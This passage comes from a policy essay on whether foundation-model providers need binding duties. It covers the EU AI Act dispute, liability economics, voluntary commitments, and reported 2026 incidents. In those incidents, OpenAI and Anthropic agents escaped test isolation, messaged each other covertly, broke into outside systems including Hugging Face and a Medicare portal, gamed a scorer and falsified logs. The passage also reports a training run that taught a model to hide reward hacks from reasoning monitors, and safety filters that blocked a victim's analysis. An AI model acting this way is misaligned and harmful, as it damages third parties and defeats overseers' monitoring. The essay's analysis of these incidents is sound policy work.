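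There are good reasons to regulate how a model is used rather than its provider. The same model can write a birthday poem or recommend a dose, and only the second is likely to injure anyone. Bonat and colleagues, citing the 2021 Stanford report that proposed the term "foundation model", note that no one can fully assess a model's harms before knowing how people will deploy it. Regulating use also treats similar harms the same way, whatever software causes them. An employer can discriminate with a small, purpose-built program that no law on foundation models would cover, and the rejected applicant is harmed just as much.

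Existing law may also address some of the risks. The German AI Association (2023), an industry body with more than 400 members, argued that medical device rules were better suited than the AI Act to regulating AI in that field, and that a second set of rules would duplicate costs.

The comparison with C is less convincing. A model can write malware for someone who asks for it, which C cannot do, and the model's provider can train it to refuse. The Future of Life Institute made a similar point about the common comparison between general-purpose AI and a hammer, which no design can stop someone from using to hit another person. It replied that restrictions on developing and distributing a technology can reduce the damage it does even when people misuse it. C is also an awkward example for Mensch because its design makes certain memory errors easy, and these have caused security holes in many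 products. No law punishes C's designers for this, but it shows how far the effects of a designer's decision can spread.

### The 2023 dispute over the AI Act

The European Union debated this question while drafting the AI Act. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, the Commission's April 2021 proposal was mainly about uses and effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models from several requirements. The Mozilla piece describes a policy brief in which researchers from the AI Now Institute and elsewhere, with 57 further signatories, argued for regulating these models throughout their life cycle.

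The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). It wanted providers of every foundation model to have duties before anyone built the model into a product. Providers of generative models, which produce text, images or sound, would also have had to include safeguards against unlawful output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) explains. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had instead proposed rules for general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes.

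Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission seemed close to a compromise on 24 October. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models and accepted stricter duties for the most powerful ones, which would mainly have affected non-European companies. Then France, Germany and Italy turned against the compromise. At a Council working group on 9 November, they and others objected to any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*.

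On 18 November, the governments of Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, or informal document for negotiations. They argued that the inherent risks lay in "the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would publish a model card, a short account of what the model can do, its limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A public body could check the cards, but nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the codes without correcting the breaches, the EU could create penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment. The governments also opposed dividing foundation models into two tiers.

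National industry seems to have influenced them. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, notes that the German government championed a local provider, Aleph Alpha, and that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been France's digital minister until the previous year, led Mistral's lobbying. This motive may explain why they made their argument so late, but it does not make the argument wrong.

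The Parliament rejected the proposal. One of its officials called it "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Axel Voss, a German member whom Meyer quotes, replied more usefully that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for others, which the Parliament was already asking for. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what providers should do than about whether anyone could compel them to do it.

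Civil society groups mostly sided with the Parliament. *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (ANSA, 2023) reports that Agnes Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, urged the three governments not to give in to the industry's claims about heavy-handed regulation. Atomium, a science and democracy organisation, warned their leaders in an open letter that companies regulating themselves might put profit before public safety. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) describes the letter and a poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain in which more than 80 percent of 1,000 respondents wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage. The poll came from the campaign group Control AI, and YouGov published it during the dispute, so it is weak evidence of what people would think after hearing both sides.

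The non-paper allowed for external checks and sanctions, though only as possibilities. Some critics overstated their case against it. The Future of Life Institute described the plan as exempting foundation models from regulation entirely, and Jascha Bareis wrote in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) that it had no external check and no means of imposing sanctions. Bareis had a stronger case in asking how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it, and in objecting that the plan moved the costs of compliance and liability from a few large companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies.

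The German AI Association's statement is better evidence on that last point, because the association agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on applications. But it still wanted providers to have a clearly defined list of minimum duties towards the firms that build on their models. Without good documentation, it argued, these firms would face a liability risk they could not manage. Some would give up on the technology, and others would move to the largest providers, which could afford to promise to cover their customers' legal costs. Since a trade body that opposes regulating models still wants a duty of documentation, the case for that duty probably rests on more than regulators' preferences.

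Stability AI, a provider of open-weight models, took a position between the two sides. In *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, it accepted binding duties but wanted them to depend on a model's actual or intended use. The Parliament's full list of duties would apply to open models meant for high-risk systems, and makers of high-risk systems could use only models that complied with it. Open models released for research or low-risk products would need to follow only general principles. Stability AI argued that a large company with a compliance department could meet the full list but that an independent researcher sharing an improved model could not. However, someone who publishes a model's weights may not know how it will be used. Stability AI suggested inferring the intention from the developer's statements, contracts and financial interests, which might work for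 a company with customers but would help less when a stranger downloads the model.

On 28 November, Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a new compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). All providers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate and document them and publish a training summary. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model. The draft presumed that a model had the capabilities needed for the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and the reach needed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Providers could show compliance by following a code of practice.

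The negotiators provisionally settled the question in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the result as close to a Commission proposal that fell between the tiered plan and the three governments' codes of conduct. The Parliament got duties that the Commission can enforce with fines, while the three governments got codes as an optional way to comply, and the heavier duties do not apply to most models. The final Act sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Spanish figure, but the duty to evaluate a model by standardised methods now applies only to models with systemic risk. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that the Act should have required adversarial testing and safeguards against abuse for all foundation models, because weak security in any of them can affect the products that use it.

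Mensch later softened his position a little. In an interview reported by Bertuzzi (2025), he still thought the Act was premature and too focused on technology, but he called it "in a workable state" and did not consider regulation Europe's biggest problem.

### Which harms each approach can reach

Rules on use work well when the harm depends on the setting and a known organisation controls that setting. An employer that uses software to rank applicants can check who gets rejected. A hospital can require a doctor to approve every dose. Regulators can find both, and both have licences or reputations to lose, so the threat of a penalty affects them.

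The threat of punishment has much less effect on someone who wants to make a poison, since poisoning people is already a serious crime. It makes more sense to prevent this misuse by acting on the model before it reaches the criminal, although Williams and colleagues warn that someone who modifies a model can cheaply undo its safety training. Flaws that spread from a model to many products are also easier to fix in the model itself. Preventing discrimination requires rules for both providers and those who use the model, because discrimination can come from the training data or from an employer's decision about how to use the model's scores.

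Some harm happens before a model has any users. A company that copies private medical records into its training data violates the patients' privacy even if it later abandons the model. Thieves can steal the weights before release. A model under test can break out of its test environment and attack other computers. Rules for deployers do not cover these cases because there is no deployer yet. Data protection, copyright and computer crime laws cover some of them, but none of these laws requires a company to assess what its unreleased model might do.

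The AI Act partly fills this gap. Spain's draft of November 2023 covered systemic risks from placing a model on the market, putting it into service or using it. The final text, in the European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), adds risks from the model's "development". According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Models used for purely internal processes can be exempt, but not if they have systemic risk.

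However, the Act's definition excludes models still in research and development, so it is hard to see how a provider could have a duty to control the risks of developing one. Perhaps the duty begins at release and also covers the earlier development, which would be too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory. California's rule on internal use comes closer to covering the period before release, but it requires a developer to summarise only the risk assessments it has made.

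## What harm have foundation models caused that nobody intended?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of several outside organisations, which neither company intended. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. These laboratory accidents are the best-documented evidence that foundation models can cause serious harm nobody intends, which is the first premise of the case for mandatory obligations on providers. The evidence of harm to ordinary users is weaker, since much of it comes from lawsuits that are still undecided, but the alleged injuries are far worse.

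### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. It did not know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it left off many of the safeguards it puts on its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left messages for one another, and began searching other companies' computers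 for anything that would help them pass.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents didn't need to steal the answers, because they had already worked out how to produce the hidden text, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

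Much of the trouble came from tasks that had no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably not allowed, but carried on. Others refused to take part. A provider that watched only a few agents could easily have misjudged the rest.

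Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had to rebuild the compromised machines, and on 16 July it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer data. OpenAI later added that its agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset and taken full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used four accounts on four public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. The incident did not affect the data of OpenAI's customers.

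When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack using leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. The company had to use an open-weight model instead. The safeguard thus caused a small unintended harm, and anyone drafting a duty to reduce risk should take such harms into account.

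METR's investigation was valuable but narrow. METR spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact any non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It judged that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. METR puts the start at 26 June, but virtually all the records it read date from 7 July or later. It did not examine OpenAI's response or the earlier incidents during training.

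The evidence of warning signs before the attack therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's own account, and it matters most for deciding whether the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security team repaired it, and the tests resumed.

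California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's own dates seem to support the state's case. The company could reply that the people who saw the early signs did not understand them, and that an agent leaving notes for another agent is very different from an attack on a stranger. But these models were being tested on their ability to break into software, so once they had reached the internet, a break-in somewhere else was a fairly obvious risk.

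### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of those runs Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open.

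In the worst case, which involved four runs against one company, Claude took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it collected there to get further into that company's systems. In the remaining case, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

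Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. That is mostly fair, since Claude had been told that its targets were fictional. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real but kept going. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised this. Either way, the distinction is a weak argument against regulation, because a rule requiring companies to check their test environments is easier to write and follow than one requiring good values.

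The breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to attribute to the peculiarities of hacking tests, because the AI agent was doing ordinary office work. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public product. After failing to get unpublished data from a government health institute, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

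OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

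The delay angered the government more than the damage did. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but it did not write to the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

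| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 2026 | From April 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
| Who found it first | The victim | The provider, in a later review | The provider, in a later review |
| When the provider told the victim | By 21 July | 27 July, for those it could reach | 10 September |
| When the public learned of it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 30 July | 23 September |
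| Confirmed damage | Some private data and credentials taken; machines rebuilt | Credentials taken from at least two companies; several hundred rows of data reached | Non-public data retrieved; no patient records found to be affected |

### Injuries alleged by users

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

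These are allegations, and causation will probably be the hardest part to prove. Saved conversations record what ChatGPT wrote, but nobody can tell from them what the person would have done without it. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and it may have helped some of them. A court can use medical records and witnesses to weigh this in a single case. To find out how often chatbots make people worse, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use one.

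The medical advice is the clearest case of unintended harm, if the states can prove it, because a user who asks about a dose wants the right answer. Suicide is a less clear case because the person may have already intended to die and asked the chatbot for help doing so. A person whom the chatbot gradually led towards a plan did not intend the harm, at least when the conversation began.

Someone might also object that Mill's harm principle lets adults take risks with their own lives. But Mill excluded children from it, and children are central to the states' complaints. An adult who believed a company's assurance that its product was safe did not knowingly accept the risk either. The states' claim about how OpenAI presented ChatGPT may therefore matter as much as their claims about what the chatbot wrote.

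### Side effects of training

A provider can also change a model unintentionally, and may not notice. Google reported an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) when it released the model in October 2026. The example involved reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Models often mention such shortcuts in the reasoning they write before answering, which gives the company a chance to catch them. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning as well.

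During training, the model became less likely to mention its reward hacks in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent at the end. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. If those signs track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

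Nobody was hurt, and the run was small and not part of any model that Google sells. But a similar accident in a larger run could disable a safeguard that providers increasingly rely on, which is monitoring a model's written reasoning. This safeguard works only if models write down what they are doing. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system, which it was not using on the July tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

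OpenAI's training may have contributed to the break-in. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that was used to develop the main model responsible, it found that the run had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common as training continued. OpenAI also thinks the agents' unauthorised messages resulted from training that taught other agents to cooperate. Downstream developers and deployers could not have detected either problem.

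### What the incident counts miss

Anthropic's review found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which is the closest thing here to a rate. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins. But these were hacking tests with safeguards turned off, and results can depend heavily on the setting. In a test that OpenAI built after the July incident, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. A drop that large would reduce Anthropic's 43 to less than one. Anthropic's figure is therefore not a reliable guide to how common or rare break-ins are in ordinary use, and it includes only those the review found.

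It is unclear what to count as an incident. The OECD's press-based incident monitor covers Anthropic's case in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), although there were three victims and six runs. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident or 700. The monitor includes hazards, which might have led to harm, as well as incidents that did. An AI model writes its summaries from news articles.

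Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion, so those cases might never have reached the press or the monitor if Anthropic had not looked for them. A retrospective review of billions of runs also uncovered the Medicare breach. A chart of incidents by the date of the news report would show a sudden wave in the summer of 2026, but some of those incidents happened earlier and came to light only because companies had started looking.

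Harms that fall under ethical use are even harder to count this way. A job applicant whom a biased model ranks too low gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant, and has no reason to contact a newspaper. Researchers find this kind of harm by comparing how a model treats different groups. The International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bommasani and colleagues drew on, relies on such research rather than a tally of incidents. It is therefore better at showing that a type of harm is real, but it cannot provide a rate for incidents that nobody recorded.

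Mandatory reports under the state laws would fill only some of the gaps. The Medicare breach would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident, since nobody reported a death, an injury or enormous damage. The Hugging Face attack might qualify. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the runs it evaluated, and the state laws cover some deception of a developer. Lawyers could still argue about whether the falsification showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

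Even a complete list of incidents would not explain why they happened. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

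### Warnings or contained accidents

People who accept all these facts still disagree about how alarming they are. One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last such warning. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. On this reading, the damage was small largely because the agents happened to be looking for information about a scorer. Agents with the same access could have deleted data or sold it. METR could not establish why so many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, so it is hard to credit any safeguard with ending the attack.

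The three cases can be read as less alarming because the damage was limited. The agents took credentials and some data, but nobody has reported an injury. All three involved models running without the safeguards that customers get, and both companies say those safeguards would have made a large difference. Anthropic searched its own records, published what it found, and reported that its newest model had stopped by itself. OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand of its agents' transcripts. On this reading, these disclosures suggest that the industry is not hiding its accidents.

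The relaxed reading is right about the damage but overstates how well companies disclosed it. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did and announced it first. Australia did not learn of a break-in at a government portal for almost three months. We know about the companies that published their incidents because they published them, so their openness is weak evidence about the rest.

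Treating these events as a warning requires a forecast as well as the facts. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows how likely it is that agents will one day kill people or permanently escape human control, and unintended harm on that scale has not occurred. But loss of control, at least in the broad sense of the term, did happen at Hugging Face in July 2026. Bommasani and colleagues had still found the evidence for it unclear in 2025. It remains unclear how much worse it could get.

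Foreseeability is much less open to dispute. A provider sued for negligence over a break-in by its own agents would now struggle to call the injury unforeseeable. Before the summer of 2026, it could perhaps have said that it had no reason to expect its agents to attack a company outside the test. It could not credibly say so now if it ran capable agents without close monitoring on tasks that may have no solution. After the Medicare breach, it could not credibly say so about an agent doing ordinary research either.

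## Would voluntary commitments or lawsuits do the job as well?

Lawsuits are a more serious alternative to binding duties than they were a year ago, because providers can now foresee break-ins by their own agents. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. It may also take precautions because it has promised to. If lawsuits or voluntary commitments would protect people as well as a binding duty, the duty is unnecessary and fails the proportionality test.

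### How liability makes a company careful

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) uses a simple economic model to explain why liability works. A company spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total expected cost, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company pays h after every accident, so its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and it chooses that same level of care.

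Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of doing $50 million of harm. Spending $1 million would cut the chance to 4 percent, and spending $3 million would cut it to 2 percent. The total expected cost is $5 million with no precaution, $3 million with the cheaper one and $4 million with the more expensive one. A strictly liable provider would choose the cheaper precaution even if no regulator required it.

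Under the negligence rule, the provider pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the right amount, the provider will take that much. But a provider that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it has no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Shavell gives research and development as an example of behaviour that courts would find hard to include in the standard of care. A provider might isolate each of its hacking tests properly and still run far too many of them. Strict liability would give it a reason to run fewer, because it would have to pay for any harm the tests caused, however careful it had been.

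### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) argues that the choice between liability and safety regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

A provider has the training records and test results for its model, and usually understands the model better than any official does. This is a good argument for relying on liability rather than detailed technical rules, because a regulator might require a useless test. It is a weak argument against duties to report and disclose, which exist to give regulators the knowledge they lack. A provider also knows little about its rivals' accidents, so a regulator that received every company's incident reports could know more about some dangers than any single company.

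A firm's ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a firm with $5 billion of assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $200 million would leave society $800 million better off and the firm $150 million worse off, so a firm that cared only about money would not take it. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem and notes that it also makes companies do too much of the risky activity. The problem is smaller for a provider that belongs to a very rich company such as Google, and it hardly arises for everyday errors such as one patient's wrong dose, because any leading provider could pay for the harm.

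That patient might never sue, however. A victim has to notice the harm, trace it to the provider and afford a lawyer. Two of the break-in victims in the Anthropic case had not noticed, and a job applicant whom a biased model ranks too low has even less chance of finding out. Cost can also prevent a suit. Shavell describes a case in which a company could prevent a harm for one hundredth of what the harm costs the victim, but suing would cost the victim more than the harm did. Nobody sues, so the company has no reason to take the precaution. An invented dose that costs a patient $2,000 in extra treatment could easily be such a case, unless many patients can sue together.

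In principle, liability has lower administrative costs than regulation, because courts and lawyers are needed only after an accident, while a regulator costs money every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Regulating foundation model providers is also fairly cheap for regulation, because there are so few of them at the frontier. Administrative cost would count heavily against supervising every small firm that builds a product on a model.

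From these factors, Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control the ordinary risks that lead to lawsuits, while the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Foundation models create both kinds of risk. A wrong dose resembles an ordinary accident, though victims may find it hard to trace. Helping to start an epidemic would fall into the second category, and the model's provider could not come close to paying for the harm.

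A government can use both regulation and lawsuits. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that neither reduces risk by the right amount on its own, because the regulator knows too little and the company may not be sued or may be unable to pay. Using both is often best. If so, a provider that has complied with its safety duties should usually remain open to lawsuits, because those duties will have missed some risks.

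### Making liability stronger

Supporters of liability can reply that the law could repair these faults without telling providers how to run their tests. If a company escapes liability for some of the harm it does, courts can charge it more when they do hold it liable. Shavell's formula sets damages at h divided by q, where h is the harm and q is the probability of being held liable. A provider that is held liable for only one in four of its $1 million accidents should pay $4 million for that one, so that its average payment per accident equals the harm.

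Multiplying damages has no effect on a firm that cannot pay them. The firm in the example above would lose only its $5 billion whether a court ordered it to pay $100 billion or $400 billion. To get around this, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The firm would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one bankrupted it.

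Suppose the same firm also has a 20 percent chance of a near miss that does $10 million of harm. A punitive award of $4.75 billion for the near miss would add $950 million to the firm's expected liability, raising it to about $1 billion, the full expected harm. So the method can work in theory, but only if near misses are common. If the chance were 10 percent, the award would have to be $9.5 billion, more than the firm has. The $4.75 billion award would also be 475 times the victim's loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional.

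The other remedy is to make providers carry insurance. A fair premium for the firm's catastrophe would be $1 billion. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, the premium falls when the risk falls, and the firm again has a reason to spend $200 million on the precaution. If the insurer can't see this, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and insurance makes the firm less careful. An insurer would therefore need to inspect the provider's tests and security much as a regulator would. It would also need to be able to pay $100 billion, or it would be judgment-proof too.

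A requirement to buy insurance is a mandatory obligation. So is a requirement that companies hold a minimum amount of assets before doing something dangerous, which Shavell lists among the responses to the problem. A minimum of $100 billion would keep almost every company out of the market. Supporters of strong liability and supporters of safety duties therefore disagree partly about which duties the law should impose. Without any such duty, liability seems adequate for harms that victims can notice, prove and recover damages for, but not for catastrophes.

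### Why rivals may cut safety work that both want

Voluntary commitments avoid most of the cost of courts and regulators and let companies try different methods. But a company can lose its lead by keeping a promise.

Suppose two firms, A and B, are about to release rival models. If they release at the same time, each earns $5 billion. If only one of them cuts its safety work, it releases earlier and earns $8 billion, while the careful firm earns $2 billion. Each firm that cuts safety work also raises the chance of an accident that would damage trust in the whole industry, at an expected cost of $2 billion to both firms. In billions of dollars, they end up with:

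| | B keeps its safety work | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safety work | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| A cuts it | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B keeps its safety work, A earns 6 by cutting its own and 5 by keeping it. If B cuts, A earns 1 by cutting and 0 by keeping. A therefore earns more by cutting whether or not B cuts, and the same is true for B. Both cut and earn 1, although both would prefer to keep their safety work and earn 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep safety work doesn't change these payoffs, so a firm that cares only about profit would make the promise and break it.

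Each firm gains $1 billion by cutting, so an expected penalty above that would change both firms' choices. A fine of $1 million, the most California can charge for one violation, would leave A with $5.999 billion instead of $6 billion. The payoffs are invented, but the same is true of any fine that is tiny beside the profit from an early release. A law with small penalties has to rely on something else, such as the embarrassment of a public lawsuit.

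The figures in the table depend on who suffers from an accident. If a firm that cut its safety work lost $4 billion itself, perhaps because its customers went to the other firm, it would do better by staying careful whatever its rival did. Shavell similarly argues that customers who fully understand a risk will pay less for a risky product, so the company has a reason to make it safer even without liability. This incentive might protect a hospital choosing between two models, but it does much less for a bystander such as Hugging Face, which was not a party to OpenAI's tests. The firms might also cooperate because they expect to compete for years and can punish each other for cheating, but only if each could see the other's safety work.

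There is some evidence that the leading companies see themselves in this position. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, agree that AI development needs to slow down. Each could slow his own company, but it would risk being overtaken.

### How companies kept the promises of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights, share information about risks, and report their models' capabilities and limits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each company up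 to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

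The results for individual promises are more useful than the overall averages. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The same paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but 17 percent matches the companies' individual scores.) The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-made sound and images, but several companies got full scores because they made no models that generate either.

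A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing. A company may guard its weights well but choose not to explain how. Some commitments were also a poor fit for several signatories, which mostly do not develop models. But the scoring was lenient in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

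So the study cannot establish how often companies broke their word, and outsiders could not find out either. That is a serious fault in a system that relies on reputation, because the public cannot punish broken promises it doesn't know about. The study also doesn't compare what the companies did with what they would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that voluntary and mandatory policies were both too new for much evidence on which works better.

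Disclosure has not improved steadily either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. The 2025 edition added companies and changed some of the questions, so a harder test may explain part of the fall. But AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, so a company that tried could still do well.

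The three most transparent companies in the 2025 index all sell mainly to other businesses, which probably ask more questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index suggests that these five have a reason to avoid a low score but little reason to seek a high one. This is roughly what one would expect if companies were responding to customers and the risk of embarrassment rather than to a regulator, since those pressures prevent the worst performance without rewarding the best.

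### A model that OpenAI did not release

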